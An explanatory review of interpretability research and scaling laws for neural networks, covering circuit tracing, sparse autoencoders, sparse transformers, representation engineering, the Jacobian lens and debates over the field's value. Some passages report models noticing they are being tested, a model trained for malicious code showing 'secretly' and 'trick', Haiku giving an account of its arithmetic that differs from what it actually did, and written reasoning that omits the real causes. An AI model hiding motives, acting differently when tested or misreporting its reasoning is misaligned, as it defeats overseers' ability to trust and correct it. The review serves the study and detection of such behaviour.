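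Following these rules takes more experiments, and researchers have to work out in advance where rival explanations predict different results. Hu and colleagues support the rules with examples like these but do not test whether researchers who follow the rules make fewer mistakes.

### Neural networks with planted algorithms

Researchers can also write an algorithm and build it into a neural network's weights instead of training the network. Such a network is a closer test case than a processor, though a hand-written algorithm may be tidier than anything a network learns. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks this way to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

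Sun and Toneva planted six algorithms in neural networks. Four sort the list and compare it with the numbers in order, while the other two use counting to detect duplicates. For each algorithm, they made 100 networks with different structures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs gave little sign of which algorithm each one used.

Sun and Toneva's method tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. The researcher first makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measures how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be as similar to the second network as to the first.

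The score is 0 if the variant is always closer to its own original, and 1 if it is closer to the other network in half the comparisons. If the variant is closer to its own original in 150 out of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.5.

Networks with the same planted algorithm had high similarity scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm. The method could thus be used to identify which networks shared an algorithm and which algorithms were broadly similar. It did not recover the algorithms themselves, so a researcher would need another method to learn how any one network worked.

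Sun and Toneva then applied the method to language models on the task of supplying the right person's name. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different sets of parts for this task. The average scores fit those findings: they were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

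The method could save work, because an explanation of a small model might also apply to a much larger one. On this task, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters matched the one with 2.8 billion. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of each model mattered for the task, which they learned from the earlier studies. So someone has to find those parts in the large model before the method can show that the small model's explanation applies to it. The method also compares activations only through linear functions, so it may miss a shared algorithm if one of the networks stores its values in another way.

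## What does analysing a neural network part by part show?

A researcher who has a neural network's weights can read every one, record every activation during a run, and repeat the run with any activation changed and everything else the same. Biologists can't do this with an animal, nor can meteorologists with the atmosphere. This access lets researchers test an explanation, but they have to think of it first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect this to be the hardest step in many cases, because a network may learn procedures that nobody would guess. They therefore prefer to start by examining the parts and see what they find.

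A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers would not have discovered the procedure it used from its answer or its explanation.

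### Why single neurons mislead

The most obvious parts to study are the network's neurons, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a pattern of activity across several neurons for each feature.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks. One network had to store five features as two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and left out the other three. When they were usually absent, it stored more than two features in those two numbers. Networks that didn't turn negative totals into zero never did this.

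Suppose the network stores the features as five arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. Its two neurons give the horizontal and vertical position of each arrow's tip.

| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first neuron rises for A, B and E and falls for C and D, so someone who studied it alone would find no single meaning.

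To recover a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow, subtracts 0.31 and sets any negative result to zero. If only A is present, the measurements for A to E are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. These steps reduce A to 0.69 and the others to zero, which removes the false signals of 0.31 for B and E that researchers call interference. But if A and C are both present, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow pointing in B's direction. The network then recovers B, which is absent, and fails to recover A and C.

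Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, about 4% of the inputs that contain A also contain another feature. If each is present in half of inputs, 94% do. Elhage and colleagues think large networks may also use superposition, but they say it is very unclear which of their results apply to those networks.

### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

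A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. Its first half takes the activations x and calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature in a dictionary, which usually has many more features than the network has neurons. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the activations. In the standard version, training minimises this loss:

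loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the total strength of all the features, multiplied by a constant λ. This second term encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time.

When B alone is present in the example, the activations are 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder whose dictionary contains the five arrows can reconstruct them exactly from B at a strength of 1, or from A and C at 1.62 each. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first option and 0.32 for the second, so the autoencoder favours the first, which is correct. The autoencoder has to learn the arrows from many examples, and researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

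The penalty can also favour the wrong answer. If A and C really are present together, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations from B alone at a strength of 0.62, with a penalty of 0.06 instead of 0.2. An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

### Linking features into circuits

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by imitating the network's calculations as well as its activations. A language model splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token to another, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token. The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLP layers' output from their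 input using a few active features. In their version, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

The transcoder's loss is again a squared error plus a penalty, but the penalty for each feature is λ tanh(c·w·a), where a is the feature's activation, w is the size of its output weights and c is a constant. Raising c·w·a from 0.1 to 3 raises the tanh from about 0.1 to 0.995, but raising it further to 30 adds almost nothing, because tanh levels off at 1. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, whereas the autoencoder's penalty keeps growing as those features activate more strongly.

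With a trained transcoder, the researchers build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but only a hundred or so are active at each token.
2. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in that run. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's, they add an error node to make up the difference.
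3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on later ones, which is its activation times the weight that connects them. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and another has 3 and −0.2, the target receives 1.0 − 0.6, or 0.4.
4. They remove the nodes and links that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.
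5. They put similar features into groups by hand and label the groups.
6. They strengthen or suppress a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns turns the effects into simple sums, but the graph then cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another. The error nodes make the graph's output match the model's exactly, but nobody can interpret them. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same next token as the model in only about half of a set of moderately difficult cases.

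Newer transcoders do somewhat better. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) had a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 on 100 prompts. The completeness score means that about 90% of the direct input to the graph's nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance, came from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score means that about 62% of the prompt's influence on the output passed through no error nodes. This score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If a tenth of the influence is lost at each step, 59% remains after five steps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that take images as well as text.

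### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed it with "Austin". Haiku could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

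When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the model itself, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it output words that were not capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

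A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this, so the swap is good evidence for the intermediate step. But the graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once. Some other swaps needed unusually strong activation, mainly when the new place was not a US state.

The researchers also tested whether a part keeps its function in other settings. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active in some academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the model can get the year of volume 36, 1995, by adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

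### Rhymes chosen in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the language model Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. This suggests that Haiku began looking for a rhyme before it started the line, even though language models write one token at a time.

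When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. Changing the features had this effect only at the line break. The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, and the line often made sense, such as one about a meadow's "verdant green". But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

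Other models plan less. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if its representation of a future word makes it write that word and also shapes the words before it. They studied five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one simple test, the models completed "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar words made correct answers less likely, and multiplying those features' activations by five corrected many mistakes.

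The larger Qwen models could also complete more than half of 985 couplets with a rhyme. They often had features for the rhyme ahead of time, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. The poem experiment therefore shows what one model can do, and other models that rhyme may work differently.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

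### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a simpler way to inspect a model, called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would change the model's final layer, then average the results over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix. To produce the list, they multiply an activation by its layer's matrix and apply the model's usual last step for choosing a token.

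When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens's lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lists sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had detected the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not otherwise done. The lens also produced "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

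This is probably the most useful result so far for someone checking a model for hidden motives, although the researchers already knew what was wrong with that model. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also moves to a higher level of description, because it replaces everything that happens after a layer with a single average. The report had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) record that it changed partly in response to their questions.

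### Dividing up the weights

Features describe a network's activations rather than the weights that compute them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that explaining a network through features makes it hard to know which weights to edit. They instead split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming activations and adds a proportional amount of another pattern to the outgoing ones.

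A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the training method looks for pieces that meet further conditions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method searches for the removals that would change the output most, which is a much harder test than removing pieces at random.

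They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had a recognisable job, such as detecting "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts words about emotions, and the edit worked as they expected. This comes closer to repairing Lazebnik's radio than most work in the field does, but the model is tiny compared with commercial ones.

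### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

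Researchers found the circuit for a task by removing as many parts as they could while keeping the model accurate on that task. They held each removed part at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

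Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It calculates the average number of opening brackets per token, and the model writes two closing brackets if that average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so with 10 tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

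However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They hope instead to use sparse networks as models of ordinary ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, together with functions that translate activations between the two. Changing how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark, then translating that change, made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark.

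Even in sparse models, most weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as near words like "called" and "shouted". A rule passed only if it applied to at most half of the text. In addition, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%.

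In repeated tests on new text, rules for when a weight matters passed reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but even a rule that passes doesn't show what the weight contributes.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objections

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that analysing neural networks part by part is probably a mistake. They say that scientists understand complex systems through higher-level properties. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. They note that a language model often behaves much the same with whole layers removed, and conclude that researchers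 learn less from single parts than from how the parts are organised.

Researchers who start from the parts do not follow every weight either. The graph for Dallas links groups of features, and each feature summarises activity across many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which also works with patterns across many neurons but usually starts from a property the researcher has chosen, such as honesty. The two sides therefore disagree more about how to find the right level than about which level is right. Removing a layer without much effect doesn't show that the layer has no function, and the same was true of many transistors in the games processor. A network with both a shortcut and a two-step route to "Austin" might still produce that answer after losing one of them.

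Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation of a large model short enough for a person to grasp will leave out rare and unusual cases, which are often the most dangerous. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and people can keep only a paragraph or so in mind. If a paragraph could replace the weights, they say, nobody would have needed such a large model.

This is right about a single explanation of a whole model. But someone who wants to know how a model closes brackets does not need to know how it writes poems, provided they can show that the rest of the model makes no difference to how it closes brackets. Researchers try to show this by searching for the removals that do the most damage. Studying a mechanism can also reveal rare cases. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used the bracket circuit to find a mistake the model makes in long lists. Higher-level descriptions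 are summaries too, so they are just as likely to leave out such cases. For example, the best learned weather models were better on average but did worse on some tests of record-breaking weather.

These replies rely heavily on small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, computers might still check explanations too long for a person to read, but people would then have to trust the computers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim similarly used a language model to write thousands of candidate rules.

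The last objection is that the field has a poor record. Hendrycks and Hiscott list these disappointments, among others:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers gave some of the network's layers random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different sentences in another collection of texts.
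- Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and the parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Google DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results.

They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should spend less on the work. The individual criticisms are mostly fair, and the first resembles the finding that a flexible enough translation can match an algorithm to an untrained network. But saliency maps relate outputs to inputs and don't describe the steps in between, so their failure is little evidence about circuits. The list also omits the study of Haiku, which had appeared seven weeks earlier. The work on sparse weights, weight pieces and the Jacobian lens came later.

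"Nonexistent" is therefore too strong now. But a better scientific record does not make this kind of analysis a dependable safety check. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation. If it found nothing wrong with a model, they would be only slightly more confident that the model was safe.

### Do the analogies hold?

Both sides compare neural networks to other complex systems. How useful a comparison is depends on whether the system's details average out, whether somebody built it to a specification, and what people can measure and change in it.

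| | Do the details average out? | Built to a specification? | What people can measure and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors and programs | Small voltage errors die away, but one faulty transistor can stop a program | Yes | Nearly everything in a simulation, less on a real chip |
| Genes and disease | Often when thousands of genes have small effects, not when one fault causes the disease | No | Genes easily, activity inside a living patient only partly |
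| Molecules and weather | Yes for molecules, no for eddies and clouds | No | Conditions at many places, but nobody can rerun a day |
| Weights and a network's behaviour | Not in general | Only the task, not the parts | Every weight and activation, in as many runs as researchers can afford |

The comparison with molecules is the weakest. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because swapping two molecules of oxygen has no effect on the weather. But shuffling the weights within each layer of a network would destroy almost everything the network had learned, even though their average and spread would stay the same. Other summaries, such as features, may still work, but researchers have to find out which ones do.

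Computer chips are a better match for what researchers can measure, but a misleading one for how the parts came about. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the Haiku study, explains that people don't program these models directly, and that the models learn their own strategies from data. Engineers made transistors fit a simple description, but nobody has done this for the features of a language model. The sparse networks of Gao and colleagues are an attempt to get closer to that, though the approach takes a lot of compute.

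Genes are the closest match to the parts of a neural network. Evolution and training both produce working systems without designing their parts, and both leave some parts with large effects and many with tiny ones. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deleted single weights, the loss changed by anywhere from less than a millionth to more than a thousandth. The history of medicine is encouraging for both component-level and higher-level approaches, since researchers have found drugs with and without starting from a molecular target.

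But biologists and psychologists often work at a higher level because they can't measure or change the individual parts. A psychologist can't record every neuron in a patient's brain, change one and repeat the same conversation. Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the psychologist's choice to complexity, but it is also due to the lack of measurements. Researchers with a network's weights don't have this problem, though they still have to make sense of billions of numbers.

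### More than one way to divide a network

Bushnaq and colleagues say it is not obvious how best to divide a network into parts. Many earlier researchers treated each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, as a part with its own job. Bushnaq and colleagues divided the same attention weights into pieces that typically extend over several heads. They call their pieces candidates for the network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

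Activations have the same ambiguity. The Jacobian lens has a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. These directions outnumber the activations' dimensions, so there are many ways to write one activation as a mixture of words. The lens's developers choose mixtures of only a few words, and they admit that the number they allow is somewhat arbitrary. In the example with five arrows, the same two activations could mean A and C together or B alone.

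Philosophers such as Williams and colleagues likewise doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Different purposes call for different divisions. An engineer who wants to edit a model needs parts made of weights. Someone who wants to know how it reached a particular answer may do better with features. An inspector looking for hidden motives may need only a list of words.

A label that is adequate for one purpose can mislead for another. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active mainly in texts about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" was adequate for the question about Dallas, where only the connection with Texas mattered, but someone who used it to predict the feature's effect in a text about state courts could easily be wrong.

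## What can be learned about a neural network without taking it apart?

A developer deciding how large a language model to build has no parts to examine, because the network doesn't exist yet. But the developer can train many smaller models, record their final losses and fit a formula to them. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. The best known predicts the loss L from two numbers:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

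N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts A/N^a by about a fifth, because 2^(−0.34) is about 0.79.

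### Correcting the best-known scaling law

The formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and published the results in 2022. A 2020 study had concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

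In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and found that the formula's constants were wrong. The last two rows of the table show what each version of the formula implies.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and a | 406 and 0.339 | 482 and 0.348 |
| B and b | 411 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
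| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

In the corrected version, no amount of training could remove 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss. Another 0.08 comes from the model's limited size and 0.08 from its limited training text. Doubling the number of parameters would therefore lower the total loss by less than 1%.

B is five times larger in the correction, but b is larger too, so the predicted loss hardly changes. B and b therefore form a sloppy combination of parameters. The difference matters much more to a developer dividing a computing budget between model size and training data. With Chinchilla's budget, 70 tokens per parameter would mean training a model of 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, instead of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

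The 2022 fit went wrong because the team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early and the result look far too precise. The team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to the computing budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the calculation from the graph and got a range more than forty times wider. Its central estimate was about 0.50, so the advice to increase parameters and text together still stands.

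Fitting a scaling law to small models is possible but takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a law in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. But small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each change to the weights. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings for each size of model, they saw no law. The law was clearly visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

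### From loss to performance on a task

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better on average, but it doesn't show whether the model can solve a maths problem. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

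Small changes in method could also alter the trend. On one question-answering task, models trained on one collection of text seemed better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Another task had an irregular trend in one study but a smooth one in a second study, which used different numbers of answer choices.

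In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy much better by leaving out the loss. They related accuracy Q directly to training computation C with the formula −log Q = A/C^α. For example, if a model answers 50% of questions correctly and a tenfold increase in computation halves −log Q, its accuracy rises to 71% after one such increase and 84% after two. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing.

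They fitted this formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Over 12 tests, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school maths problems.

These results are compatible with those from the 46 tasks. Krajewski and colleagues used one network design and a fixed mixture of training text, and predicted only a short way ahead. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, so it can't predict when models will first be able to do a task. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even when their designs differ. Loss may therefore work well for comparing designs but poorly for comparing training data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a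 neural network, but still describes reliable prediction on particular tasks as a challenge.

### Treating training as a physical process

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers are beginning to develop a theory that explains such regularities, which it calls learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, the theory describes averages over many parts instead of following each one. Researchers already know the exact rule by which training changes every weight, so the difficulty comes from the number of weights and their interactions.

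Theorists can study a layer's neurons as a whole by imagining that there are infinitely many of them. The result depends on how the network scales down the neurons' combined output. It can divide the total by the number of neurons or by the square root of that number, which for a layer of 10,000 neurons means dividing by 10,000 or by 100. With the square root, each weight hardly moves during training, so theorists can solve the equations, but the network doesn't learn new features. Dividing by the full number means the weights have to move further to have the same effect, and the network does learn features. Theorists once studied mainly the square-root version, which leaves out feature learning, one of the most important things that real networks do.

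During training, a network's sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss as the weights change, tends to rise to 2 divided by the learning rate and then stay close to that value. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and at a rate of 0.1 the limit is 20. If the loss were a simple bowl, each step would multiply the distance from the bottom by 1 − 0.1 × sharpness. At a sharpness of 19 this factor is −0.9, so the weights overshoot the bottom but get closer each time. At 21 it is −1.1, so they move further away with every step. In a real network, these growing swings move the weights to a region where the loss is less sharp. Researchers have observed this in several kinds of network when each step uses the whole training set.

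Learning mechanics explains little about what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology. Learning mechanics also can't yet explain scaling laws. No theory reliably predicts their exponents from the data and the design of a realistic network, so developers have to measure them.

### Reading and steering with a direction

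Researchers can use representation engineering to find out whether a trained network represents a property such as honesty. They collect pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that property, record the network's activations for each prompt, and subtract the average activation for one side of the pairs from the average for the other. The difference is a direction in activation space.

Suppose two neurons have average activations of 4 and 1 on honest prompts, and 1 and 5 on dishonest ones. Subtracting the dishonest averages from the honest ones gives the vector (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A researcher can use this direction as a probe by multiplying a new text's two activations by these numbers and adding the results. The honest average scores 1.6 and the dishonest one −3.4, so a text with activations of 3 and 2 looks more honest than dishonest,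 because its score of 0.2 is closer to 1.6. The direction can also be used as a steering vector, which is added to activations to change them. Adding five times the direction to the dishonest average gives the honest one.

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used representation engineering to make models more honest, harder to attack and ignorant of some dangerous subjects. They give no figures for these results, and Hendrycks helped do the research. Researchers have also steered models to reduce their awareness of being tested.

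The method finds only properties that somebody thought to look for. If the honest prompts were also more polite, the direction would partly measure politeness. A probe can accurately detect a property that the network doesn't use. Steering tests whether the direction affects the network's behavior, but a strong push can create activations that never occur in normal use.

### Representations that a model can put into words

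*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, starts from words instead of properties chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens has a direction for every token, and Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that combine a few of these directions the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a small shared store that many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

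Their main experiments replace one word's direction with another's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6. Across 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random, the answer changed to match the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

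The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth in the network. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out how many legs it has.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a direction for each intermediate idea without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the idea and subtracting the average for all the ideas. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the J-space part fixed. So most of a direction found by contrasting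 prompts may have little to do with how the model reasons.

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name its language and a famous author who wrote in it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or finding answers in a text.

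The exchanges often fail. In one experiment, the researchers replaced an idea in 16 kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital, language or continent. This gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. Most failures involved ideas that had registered only weakly in the lens, including number words.

The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space or explain how an idea enters it. They warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass it after enough training, as writing Spanish does, so they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would detect every dangerous plan. The main experiments used models from one company, although *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model.

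### Changing one thing in a prompt

People can test what causes a neural network's answers without seeing its activations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake the language model Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a line of code. The code multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down and adds a number called "min". If max is 10 and min is 2, multiplying and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

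This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, because nothing else in the prompt changed and the difference is far too large to be chance. Further edits showed that "upper" and "lower" also caused it but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. These results don't show how the names affected the calculation inside the network. Prompt edits can also mislead if they change several things at once. Someone who rewrote the code in another language while renaming the numbers wouldn't know which change had helped.

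The researchers automated this process. One AI model reads 30 responses to each of many prompts and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then tests 5 to 15 edits, and a second model judges how well the results support the explanation. A full investigation costs about $1–2. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when "love" replaced "I'm hooked on".

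### Does written reasoning give the real causes?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out what caused the answer. Researchers often check for this by planting a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model answers B when the prompt contains a hint for B, and A when the researcher removes the hint. The hint caused the answer, so written reasoning that supports B but leaves out the hint is unfaithful. If the model answers B either way, reasoning that leaves out the hint may be accurate.

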